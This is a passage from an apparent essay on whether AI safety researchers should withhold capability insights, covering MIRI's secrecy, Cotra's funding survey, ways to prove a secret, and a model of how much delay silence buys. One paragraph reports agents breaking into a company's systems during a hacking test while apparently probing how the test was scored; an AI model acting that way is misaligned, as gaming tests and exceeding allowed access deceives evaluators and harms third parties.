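This result depends heavily on his guesses. He was sympathetic to estimates between 0 and 0.9 for the number of days returned. At 0.2, the time returned is worth only 0.4 of a day now, and the world is worse off. He didn't recommend speeding up agents on purpose. But if speeding them up is roughly neutral, it matters less that test results might do so by accident.

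Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against using up an overhang, because doing so means discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. According to Conjecture, for a few years few people knew about this technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to do it, which made them much more capable. Conjecture concluded that the delay had drastically slowed progress.

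Christiano gives a different account, in which several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release and OpenAI staff had discussed it even earlier. He thought it had failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it didn't yet work very well. If he is right, keeping it secret would have made little difference. Conjecture's example shows that a useful idea can stay obscure for years, but nobody had to hide this one, so it is weak evidence about what deliberate secrecy can achieve.

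A reader of Christiano's post thought that techniques for training the underlying model were bad to share, but that tests and their results were good to share. The reader also thought it was fine to share better prompts, and programs that help an existing model do more, because they don't require a more powerful model that nobody understands.

Testing what models can do can also help people improve them. Engineers can learn what to work on next from a report that an agent usually fails when it has to recover from a mistake, and Christiano was willing to publish small improvements in agent design if it was hard to separate them from the test results. But someone could still agree with both him and Byrnes by withholding an idea for training models while publishing careful tests of what existing models can do.

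### Asking before funding the tests

Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, consulted other people before acting on a similar belief. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) invited researchers to apply for money to build difficult tests for language model agents and to study the real-world effects of language models. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, since she might have been about to fund something that most informed people would want to stop.

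She therefore wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on extinction-level and similar risks from AI for several years, choosing them from different parts of the field. As she reported in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, 30 of them replied. She asked whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside whether she had better things to do:

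| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

They were less confident at first. Sixteen liked the idea immediately, and 11 felt torn. Most of them, 25, rated the independence of their own views at four or five out of five.

The survey has some weaknesses. Cotra chose the recipients, told them she wanted to go ahead and knew how at least some of them had answered. She worked for an organisation that funds the field, so some people may have hesitated to criticise her plan. She was also married to Christiano, although she made ARC Evals ineligible for the money. But the 17 people who didn't reply couldn't have changed the majority, because 25 of the 47 recipients were in favour.

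In the written answers, Daniel Kokotajlo was positive but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. Oliver Habryka supported small projects that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million, but thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training an advanced model on a wide variety of games. His distinction is close to the one between testing a model and improving it.

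Soares did not know whether the funding would help. He agreed that people probably need to be able to see what AI systems can do, but he feared that tests would give them a false sense of security. He also thought that nobody had a workable plan for when a test found something dangerous. This is a better objection than the worry about speeding up AI, because the benefits Christiano expected depend on people responding well to what they learn.

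### How the argument looks in 2026

The risk that a published test will attract investors has become much less important. In 2023 such a test might have persuaded someone that agents were worth taking seriously, but by 2026 companies were already selling agents and using them in their own research. Good tests are still scarce. In a later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said it urgently needed harder ones, because some existing tests were already too easy to show how capable the best systems were. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, had the same problem by May 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that METR's measurements were unreliable for systems that could do tasks taking a skilled person more than 16 hours.

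Christiano's optimism about agents has held up less well. He thought they might become as useful as people before there was any serious reward hacking, which is when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That is close to the reward hacking Christiano had hoped to avoid, and it weakens his claim that speeding up agents is roughly neutral. But it strengthens his case for publishing what agents do, since outside safety researchers could hardly study this behaviour if companies kept it secret.

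## What does silence cost a researcher's career and credibility?

Employers and funders judge researchers mostly by work they can see. A safety researcher who withholds a capability insight gets no citations, job offers or grants for it. If someone else later finds and publishes the idea, that person will usually get the credit. The researcher who withheld it may struggle to convince anyone that they ever had the idea.

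### Credit for work nobody can see

Suppose two researchers each have five good results in three years. One publishes all five, and the other withholds two because they might make AI systems more powerful. To a hiring committee, the second researcher looks like someone who had fewer ideas, even though the two withheld results may well have been that researcher's best.

One participant in the 2022 discussion of Wentworth's rules had considered becoming much more secretive but decided mostly against it. This person wrote that most researchers find it difficult to support themselves if they can't show their work.

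How much silence hurts a researcher's career depends on who knows about the work. A company researcher can be promoted for a secret result if their manager has read it, but someone who hides the result from their manager too gets no credit for it. Even the promoted researcher is at a disadvantage when looking for another job, because they can't describe their best work in the interview.

Some people limit the damage by also doing visible work. One MIRI employee, whose technical work was mostly on nondisclosed research, also interviewed engineers, taught at workshops and managed grants for people who wanted three months to study machine learning. A later employer could ask about any of that. Another researcher, whose work MIRI funded, said that the nondisclosure policy had no direct effect on them. They published the vast majority of their work because they avoided research they thought would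 increase the risk. Dropping an idea early harms a career less than finishing it and hiding it, since the researcher can use the time for something publishable.

People in computer security can get credit for preventing harm that never happens. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, once fixed several crashes as security flaws because it presumed an attacker could exploit them with enough effort, although nobody had shown how. According to a commenter in a discussion of what AI safety could learn from security, developers get public credit for such work partly because people have already turned tens of thousands of very similar flaws into serious attacks. Alignment researchers have no such record and disagree about which dangers are real. If one of them claims to have averted a disaster by keeping quiet, nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

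### First-hand accounts

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the formal nondisclosure policy. She had turned down a job at Google and accepted lower pay to go there. Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes how MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, taught workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI.)

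Taylor learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' secret projects. MIRI told its researchers not even to ask each other about their work, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive who could put people with similar projects in touch. Someone also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that a real conversation about this in MIRI's circle would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous those forecasts were.

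She didn't say any of this damaged her career. She counted some of her research at MIRI, including her part in logical induction, among her best. She had no reason to believe that Google or a university would have been better for her career.

Taylor described harm to her health. She had a psychotic break in October 2017, and in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she wrote that MIRI's secrecy had contributed to it, partly because she couldn't talk about things that frightened her. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed this in a reply to her first post. He mainly blamed the influence of a social circle outside MIRI. The man at the centre of that circle disagreed with him, and so did Taylor. Conflicting recollections on a forum can't establish what caused her illness, so her case is weak evidence about how secrecy affects people in general.

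Taylor had kept quiet for years, largely because she was afraid. Soares, her former boss, replied to her account that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he thought he recognised some of the conversations she described, and he felt misunderstood. He praised her research and wished her well. He was also uneasy about replying at all, since people may be less willing to air grievances if a former employer criticises what they say.

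Readers also argued about the rule against asking colleagues what they were doing. One called secrecy inside the organisation "nuts", because a small group trying to stay ahead of the rest of the world needs its members to talk to each other. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes let secrets slip. A third said that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to introduce rules.

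A critic of the rule, apparently Taylor, replied that it hid only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build an AI system. She suggested letting people say they were on a secret project without saying which one. Everyone else could then have discussed their work freely. Her version seems better, unless MIRI had some reason to hide even the number of people involved.

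In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, announced that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team as part of its change of strategy and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Secrecy wasn't the reason he lost the job, but highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always thought that something would happen if they got a good enough result, but he wasn't clear what. He also thought that the lack of outside feedback slowed research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

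Demski still believed that some work should be secret, but he planned to write more in public, perhaps publish academic papers, and let people listen to more of his research calls. He also asked readers to fund him directly. One who signed up said they had learned many important things from his writing, and another chose the $500 tier. If Demski had worked only on secret projects, he would have had much less to show potential donors.

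A commenter on Kwa's experience, who gave no names or details, had heard a few people say that MIRI's confidentiality norms harmed them, and that some had found the norms fairly paralysing. The commenter also defended the arrangement, arguing that Soares and Yudkowsky can choose to work closely only with people who accept confidentiality, and that anyone who finds the terms too burdensome can decline. That is reasonable for an experienced researcher, but a newcomer has to agree before knowing what they won't be able to discuss, or what their mentor won't tell them.

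These accounts are few. Taylor, Demski and Kwa all come from one institute, and the others are anonymous and second-hand. None of the three says secrecy lost them a job, grant or promotion. Kwa's main complaint, in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, was that his team heard useful criticism too late. The argument that secrecy does great harm to careers therefore rests mostly on how hiring and funding work, and nobody has measured the harm. The people who suffered most may be the least likely to write about it, particularly if they have left the field or promised to keep quiet.

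Classified work offers a partial comparison. A commenter who had done such work at an American company got the impression that employees had to report any financial or mental health problem to the security office. The office would tell the military, which might revoke their clearance. Some employees would immediately lose their jobs if that happened, and the commenter's own prospects would have suffered. This gave people good reason to hide problems until they became serious. The commenter had never needed help with such a problem and admitted that these impressions might be wrong. AI safety groups don't issue clearances, but they could create the same incentive if researchers who admit they find secrecy hard lose access to the best projects.

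### When an employer has a claim on the idea

According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the companies that build AI models increasingly do the work of making them safe. Many of the people who stumble on capability insights during safety research will therefore be company employees, who are less free to stay silent than independent researchers.

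An employment contract may give the company the rights to whatever its staff invent at work and require them to report it. If an interpretability researcher with such a contract notices a way to halve the cost of training, the company will probably insist on keeping it out of journals, but hiding it from the company could be a breach of contract. The company would find it hard to discover an idea that the researcher had never written down, but testing the idea on the company's computers would leave records, and the researcher might face dismissal or a lawsuit. Contracts and local laws differ, and a vague hunch is harder to classify than a tested method, so the researcher would need a lawyer to tell them what they had to report.

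Whistleblower laws don't obviously help researchers who withhold capability insights, because these laws protect people who report something, such as a crime or a danger to the public. A law could fully protect an employee who tells a regulator that a model is unsafe, yet do nothing for one who declines to tell a manager how to make the model cheaper, since that employee hasn't reported anything.

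It is probably safest for researchers to act before they have an insight to hide. They can ask to move off a project that seems likely to produce capability gains, or resign openly, as O'Callahan did from Google. If they already have an insight, they can report it and argue that the company shouldn't use it. Reporting it is better for their job and their record than hiding it, but they can no longer prevent the company from using the idea.

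### Funding without deference

An independent researcher has no employer but still needs money. In 2022, people in the LessWrong community discussed how to treat someone who says their ideas are too dangerous to share. It started with the complaint that nobody can check such a person's work, which looks to outsiders like no work at all.

One participant saw problems with both secrecy and publication. People can lie about their private insights without being held to account, but publishing an idea that could plausibly lead to a world-ending technology also seems bad. The participant compared Yudkowsky's position to academic tenure. Yudkowsky had written a great deal in public that demonstrated insight into alignment, and had said he intended to solve the problem. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had then more or less guaranteed him support.

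The participant proposed giving such "sorcerers" secure funding without trusting their opinions or taking instructions from them when those depend on work they haven't shared. Suppose a funder pays a theorist for five years because of excellent earlier papers, and the theorist then announces that interpretability is a dead end, for reasons too dangerous to explain. The funder can keep paying, and interpretability researchers can continue their work. The funder is betting that the theorist does good work when left alone, whereas a researcher who gave up interpretability would be betting that a hidden argument they can't check is correct.

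Funding of this kind would make silence much less damaging to a researcher's career, because someone with a guaranteed salary doesn't need to publish to win the next grant. They would also have less reason to exaggerate what they are hiding. But the funding would remove a check on laziness and error. The participant also saw a social problem, because people tend to assume that anyone with tenure deserves general trust.

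Funders would still have to choose whom to support. Yudkowsky had already written publicly for years, but a recent graduate whose only good idea is dangerous has no comparable record, and a sensible funder would probably turn them down.

Taylor's follow-up shows how hints about hidden knowledge can go wrong. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed for AGI were probably already available and someone just had to put them together. He wouldn't say how but encouraged her to work it out, which she considered far beyond her abilities. Soares later said he hadn't meant to call the claim highly probable and hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. A few questions would ordinarily have cleared this up, but she couldn't ask for the details that would have shown what he meant.

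### How much a claim of secret knowledge is worth

Someone who wasn't against tenure warned that many people in AI say they have secrets that could lead to AGI. Many of them have somewhat impressive achievements, but those fall far short of what would make the claim believable. Without other evidence, this person argued, outsiders should put the chance that any particular researcher has such secrets at about zero.

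Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI researcher in 10,000 has an idea that would bring AGI much closer. A researcher with such an idea has a 50% chance of hinting at having one. A researcher without one has a 5% chance of giving the same hint, out of vanity or by honest mistake. Among 10,000 researchers, about 500 will then hint falsely, and an average of 0.5 will hint truthfully. Hearing the hint raises the probability that the speaker has such an idea from 0.01% to about 0.1%.

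The claim would be even weaker evidence if people with dangerous ideas were careful. If they hinted at their ideas only 5% of the time, the same rate as people who had none, a listener would learn nothing from a hint.

More modest claims are easier to believe. A researcher who mentions an unpublished trick that makes training slightly cheaper may well be telling the truth, because plenty of people find such tricks. But few people would give the researcher secure funding or special authority for it.

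People who are wrong about a danger also face little penalty. One commenter in the discussion of computer security complained that people forget a warning that comes to nothing but treat someone whose warning comes true as an oracle. A researcher who claims to be hiding something dangerous risks even less, because if no disaster follows, they can say their silence prevented it.

### Ways to prove a secret

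The person who made the base-rate argument suggested three ways to provide evidence of a secret without revealing it: demonstrate what it can do, let a third party evaluate it, or do public work that is impressive in a similar way.

A claim to secret knowledge is most convincing when backed by a demonstration. *Occupational Infohazards* points out that mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used secret knowledge to win mathematical duels. This works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Someone with a secret method for solving *x*³ + 6*x* = 20 can announce that *x* is 2, and anybody can confirm that 8 + 12 = 20 without learning the method. Taylor complained that Soares and others who hinted at secret knowledge about AGI didn't use it to win bets or make persuasive arguments.

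An AI researcher might train a surprisingly capable model on a small budget, then let people test it without seeing how it works. If anyone with a real breakthrough would pass the test, and anyone without one would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of faking it, passing would raise the probability that the earlier researcher's claim is true from 0.1% to about 91%.

But Wentworth advised researchers to avoid impressive public demonstrations, so someone who really fears the consequences can't safely use the best proof in public.

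Computer security has a blunt norm that people who report a flaw should show a working attack or go away. Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, came with a program that could read passwords out of a password manager. One commenter believed that Intel, the chipmaker, took the flaw seriously only because of demonstrations like this. Another asked why, in that case, cryptographers had held a conference in 2006 on protecting codes against quantum computers, when the best demonstration at the time had split 15 into 3 × 5. Cryptographers could check that threat on paper because the method a large quantum computer would use was already public. A researcher who keeps an idea secret offers neither a working attack nor an argument that others can check.

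The researcher can avoid the publicity by showing the idea privately to someone outsiders trust, who then reports only whether it is any good. But reviewers make mistakes, and those matter most when the claim is extraordinary. Suppose a reviewer endorses 80% of real breakthroughs and 5% of false ones. An endorsement would raise the probability that the AGI claim is true from 0.1% to only about 1.6%. For a more ordinary claim, such as a training trick of a kind that works one time in ten, the same endorsement would raise the probability from 10% to 64%.

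Outsiders also need a reason to trust the reviewer. In a discussion about donating to alignment research, someone suggested following recommendations from people you trust. Another asked how non-expert donors could choose those advisers except by how good they looked, which is how they would otherwise have chosen a charity. A reviewer is also one more person who might leak the secret.

Comparable public work carries less risk of a leak, but it shows only that a researcher is capable, not that they have a particular secret. Logical induction gave people good reason to think that MIRI's researchers could solve hard problems about mathematical reasoning. It was much weaker evidence that they could find an alternative to gradient descent, which they largely failed to do. The more closely public work resembles the secret, the better evidence it is and the more likely it is to give the secret away.

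A researcher who mainly wants to prove that they had an idea early can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as the 64 letters and digits produced by SHA-256, a common one. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find another text that produces the same string.

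The researcher writes down the idea, adds a long random number, and posts a hash of both somewhere with a reliable public date. Without the random number, someone could guess the idea, hash the guess and see whether it matches. If another person later publishes the idea, the researcher can reveal the original text and the number. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one posted earlier.

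A match proves that the text existed by that date. It doesn't prove that the researcher wrote it, that the idea works, or that they withheld it for safety. A dishonest person could post hashes of 100 contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many hashes that person has posted. Credit will normally go to whoever published, since other people learned the idea from them. But a hash takes almost no effort to make, and it might help persuade a hiring committee that a candidate is often ahead of the field.

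### Why funders supported MIRI anyway

MIRI had predicted that nondisclosure would make fundraising harder, but it received its largest grant up to then while the policy was in force. Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750 for general support. According to MIRI (2020), about $6.24 million of this came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Together with about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, this would give MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets.

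In its December update, MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy had supplied more than two-thirds of the total. MIRI didn't hold a formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because its plans were changing. It planned to make its case to donors when those plans were more solid.

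Open Philanthropy set the grant's size by combining the judgements of committee members. General support isn't tied to a particular project, so MIRI could spend the money on research it hadn't described in public. This is close to the tenure proposed in 2022, in which a funder backs people without requiring them to publish results. The grant shows that some well-informed people thought MIRI was a good bet, but not that its secret research was any good. MIRI's leaders gave up on its main project about eight months after announcing the grant.

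Ordinary donors had less information. One reviewer of AI safety charities agreed that researchers shouldn't publish safety work that might advance capabilities, but asked how donors who couldn't read the work could tell whether the researchers were doing something valuable or slacking off. Donors who accept "trust me" risk giving their money to charlatans, but if they always refuse, they will fund only research that is safe to publish and may miss valuable work that isn't.

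The researcher who published most of their MIRI-funded work thought it fair enough to judge alignment organisations only by their public output. By that standard, MIRI earned credit for some good mathematics but none for its largest project. In the discussion below Soares's reply to Taylor, one defender insisted that MIRI was a research group and not an advocacy group, because it had said basically nothing for four years. That silence was weak evidence of research, since MIRI could have been just as quiet if the research had stopped.

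Taylor objected that MIRI asked a lot of its employees and donors based on extraordinary claims about its potential impact, while withholding the information they needed to evaluate those claims or decide whether the secrecy was justified. This is mostly right, although MIRI had published its general reasons for secrecy and then admitted the failure. Donors couldn't tell from those general reasons whether a particular project was dangerous or going well.

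*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes a related complaint, that in some areas of research nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, whether it succeeded, or why. For a decade or more, MIRI had been the default choice for people who read about AI safety and wanted to donate or apply for a job, so many newcomers had to decide whether to trust an organisation whose main work they couldn't examine.

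A reader raised the matter again under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, arguing that secrecy might be reasonable when MIRI approached large private donors but was a poor strategy for raising substantial sums from the public. The reader wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. For any project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still disclose roughly what kind of project it was, how many hours had gone into it and whether it was still going. These facts would do very little to help anyone build a more powerful AI system.

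A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI had led to the closed research, but that MIRI had a different reason for not publishing exhaustive lists. It wanted the freedom to try unusual plans, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one or defend it afterwards. The employee accepted that donors who want to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less. The employee could now point donors willing to back a range of experiments, many of which would fail, to visible work, including a book and the output of MIRI's technical governance team.

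## How much delay can silence buy?

A researcher who withholds a capability insight gives up credit, useful criticism and perhaps a grant. In return, the world may get more time before AI becomes dangerous. Nobody can measure that time, but a simple model with invented numbers can show what it depends on.

### From a late paper to a late AI system

Suppose 20 research groups could each find and publish the same idea, each at an average rate of once every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. Their combined rate, *L*, is 20 × 0.05, or one a year. If the groups work independently and the rate stays constant, the average wait until one of them publishes is 1/*L* years, so one person's silence delays the idea by 12 months on average. With 200 groups, *L* is ten a year and the average delay is 1.2 months.

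If *L* is the average yearly rate at which others would publish the idea, the chance that it is still unpublished after *t* years is e^(−*Lt*). When *L* is one a year, half of such ideas come out within about eight months, 37% stay unpublished for at least a year, and 5% for at least three years. A researcher can roughly estimate *L* from where the idea came from. Dozens of groups may be close to an idea that was the obvious next step after a paper the whole field read last month, while perhaps nobody is close to one that needed an unusual combination of knowledge.

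Delaying a paper may not delay AI. The idea may not work, developers may ignore it, or they may make progress another way. An estimate of the delay to AI is the delay in publication multiplied by the chance that the idea works, the chance that developers would have adopted it, and the share of the idea's delay that carries over to AI progress as a whole.

| | Ordinary idea | Important idea |
|---|---|---|
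| Average delay in publication | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chance that it works | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Chance that developers would have adopted it | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of the delay that passes to AI progress | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected delay to AI progress | about half a day | about 4.3 months |

Withholding the important idea causes 240 times as much delay as withholding the ordinary one. If a researcher withholds 20 ordinary ideas and one important one, about 92% of the expected delay comes from the important one. Almost all the benefit of a strict policy like MIRI's therefore comes from a few ideas, but the policy slows down work on all the others too.

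Important ideas also tend to attract more people. If 200 groups were looking for the important idea instead of 20, withholding it would cause a delay of only about 13 days. Withholding an idea is most useful when the idea is important and nobody else is likely to think of it.

### How much of the delay lasts

How much of an idea's delay carries over to AI progress is probably the hardest number to estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an idea that makes training *m* times as efficient is worth ln *m* / ln 3 years of progress. A trick that makes training 10% more efficient is worth about a month. The transformer, the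 network design behind most modern language models, made training an estimated 7.2 times as efficient, or about 1.8 years of progress.

While the 10% trick stays secret, developers are about a month behind where they would have been. Once somebody else publishes it, developers can catch up. If they build a dangerous system several years later, little of the delay may remain, except any caused by slower research in the meantime. They could also have made up for the missing trick by buying about 10% more computing power.

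A withheld trick therefore matters most if it is still secret when developers are about to build the dangerous system. If they are five years from that point and *L* is one a year, the chance that the trick stays secret that long is less than 1%. If only two groups could find it, *L* is 0.1 a year and the chance is about 61%.

An idea that other discoveries depend on is different. If nobody can start the next stage of research without it, delaying it by a year could delay everything that follows by most of a year. This is closer to what Soares feared from deconfusion, and to the missing piece that Byrnes imagined a pioneer searching for. But it is hard to know in advance that there is no way around a missing idea.

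Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. Withholding the important idea in the table would gain nearly three-quarters as much time as halting every AI company in the country. These aren't quite the same kind of delay, but the comparison suggests that the higher set of numbers applies to very few ideas.

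The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers when delay is worthwhile in an essay on capability restraint, his term for slowing AI development to leave time for safety. He accepts that during a delay people will go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might have prevented, and that civilisation will remain exposed to other disasters. He puts those risks at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilisation. On these assumptions, delay is worthwhile if each year of it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

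If a year of delay reduces the risk by one percentage point, withholding the important idea reduces it by about 0.36 points and withholding the ordinary one by about 0.0015. But these figures hold only if safety research continues at its usual speed. A researcher who also hides the idea from people working on alignment may lose some or all of the benefit.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can raise *L* by helping every group work faster. If they help groups find ideas twice as fast, the 12-month delay in publication falls to six months.

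*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the available evidence in September 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about four. Another source reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. If groups rediscovered ideas faster by the same factors, the 12-month delay would fall to between six and nine months on METR's figures, three months on Anthropic's and six weeks on the code figure.

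These numbers probably exaggerate the effect on rediscovery. An engineer can write eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR pointed to research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's. But METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. This matters to a researcher deciding whether to withhold an idea, because rival groups could rediscover it sooner even without full automation.

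Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, as better AI improved the research that produces better AI. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research effort, which they put at about 1; the increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability; and the rise in capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. Each extra point of capability must therefore increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, which gives a product of about 0.59. They think the percentage has been rising.

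Rediscovery can become much faster even if the product never reaches 1. If each point of capability raises research productivity by 9%, a ten-point rise multiplies it by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4. If *L* rises by the same factor, the 12-month delay falls to about five months. The calculation is very uncertain, partly because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI systems for research.

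AI will make some ideas easier to rediscover than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. So an AI system might soon find a withheld trick for faster training by trying thousands of variations, while a new theory of reasoning might stay hidden much longer. Silence would then buy the least delay for the tricks that companies could use immediately.

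The need for computing power and human review can also limit how much AI speeds up research as a whole. A system that suggests ten times as many experiments still needs chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce its released models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's main constraint is now human review of the code its AI produces. If coding takes half of a project and becomes ten times as fast, but testing and review take as long as before, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast.

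Anthropic has described a future in which these limits matter much less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company thinks it is heading towards a point where people still set the direction but 100 of them can do the work of 10,000 or more. If every group in the model found ideas 100 times as fast, the 12-month delay would fall to less than four days. An idea could then stay hidden for even a few months only if nobody else was looking in the right place.

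AI can also increase the harm from publishing, by making an idea easier to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published papers. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark 15 months later. This suggests that the theory-practice gap offers less protection once an idea is public, though it doesn't show that systems can find an idea nobody has given them. Suppose AI doubles *L* and also doubles the chance that developers would adopt the ordinary idea, from 0.3 to 0.6. The two changes cancel out, and silence still causes a delay of about half a day.

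Groups that use the same AI model may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, because the model could suggest the same idea to all of them. A researcher who got an idea from a widely available model should assume that others will soon get it too.

### Ten people with the same idea

Sometimes several people have the same idea and each decides separately whether to publish it. Only one of them has to publish for everyone to learn the idea, so it can become public even if all of them are fairly cautious. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

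The curse can operate even when everyone has good intentions and the same values. Suppose publishing an idea would do one unit of net harm. Each person estimates the effect with a normally distributed random error, with a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if they estimate a net benefit. One person acting alone would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With ten people, someone would do so about 82% of the time, and it would be the person who underestimated the harm most.

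If the ten could vote, and published only when at least six were in favour, they would release the harmful idea about 0.2% of the time. This assumes their errors are independent. If they had all learned about AI risk from the same few writers, they might make the same mistake.

A unanimity rule like Conjecture's would err the other way, because the person most afraid of an idea could block something useful. If publishing would do one unit of good, all ten would agree to it only 18% of the time, while a majority vote would release it about 99% of the time.

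People who have the same idea often don't know about each other and can't vote on whether to publish it. Each can still allow for the others by publishing only if the benefits seem to outweigh the harms by a wide margin. In the example above, all ten would have to require a margin of about 1.1 units to bring the chance that any of them wrongly publishes back down to 16%.

The delay model largely supports Wentworth's reply that such a widely held idea will come out anyway. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of publishing in any given year, the first will publish after about 11 months on average, even if nobody else finds the idea. Other people probably will find it, since ten already have.

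Restraint can still be useful despite his reply. If one of the ten definitely keeps quiet, there is a 39% chance that none of the other nine publishes within a year. That chance of an extra year hardly matters for an ordinary idea, but it might be worth having for an important one, and the holders could improve it by finding each other and agreeing to wait.

### If most people kept quiet

In the delay model, *L* counts only groups that would publish. Suppose again that 20 groups could each find an idea at a rate of 0.05 a year. If all would publish it, the average wait for publication is one year. The wait rises to two years if half would keep the idea to themselves, and to ten years if 18 would.

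Each group that decides to keep quiet therefore adds more delay than the one before. Going from 20 groups that would publish to 19 adds less than three weeks, while going from two to one adds ten years. So withholding can seem futile to someone who expects everyone else to publish, but very worthwhile to someone whose colleagues are already keeping quiet.

Carlsmith describes similar incentives in a race between two countries. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence, 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you have good reason to rush too. If you expect your rival to hold back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, so you may prefer to hold back even without a treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing whatever the other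 does. Carlsmith thinks people who assume AI development must be a prisoner's dilemma may help cause the race they expect.

He also acknowledges that someone who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless. In the delay model, such people limit how much delay everyone else can achieve. If ten of the 20 groups think the worry is silly, the average wait can't exceed two years, however disciplined the other ten are. Most people who could find a capability insight are outside the small community that debates withholding it, so persuading them might add much more delay than making that community stricter.

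Scientists have sometimes agreed on such limits. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview, MIRI's Malo Bourgon uses the example of germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that people can pass on to their children, to answer the worry that limits on AI research would require a police state. He says tens of thousands of people could do this work on their own, but the scientific community has made it taboo. People occasionally break the taboo, and when they get caught, their colleagues ostracise them and they lose their funding.

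A taboo of this kind would probably work better against publishing capability insights than against using them. Everyone can see who wrote a paper, so a researcher who publishes to gain reputation could lose it by breaking the taboo. But outsiders usually can't tell which unpublished methods went into a company's model. The company could respect a taboo on publishing and still use everything it found, much as it already does with trade secrets.

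### Making publication illegal

A law could constrain people whom a taboo doesn't persuade. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that could make AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think that limits on computing power would fail without it.

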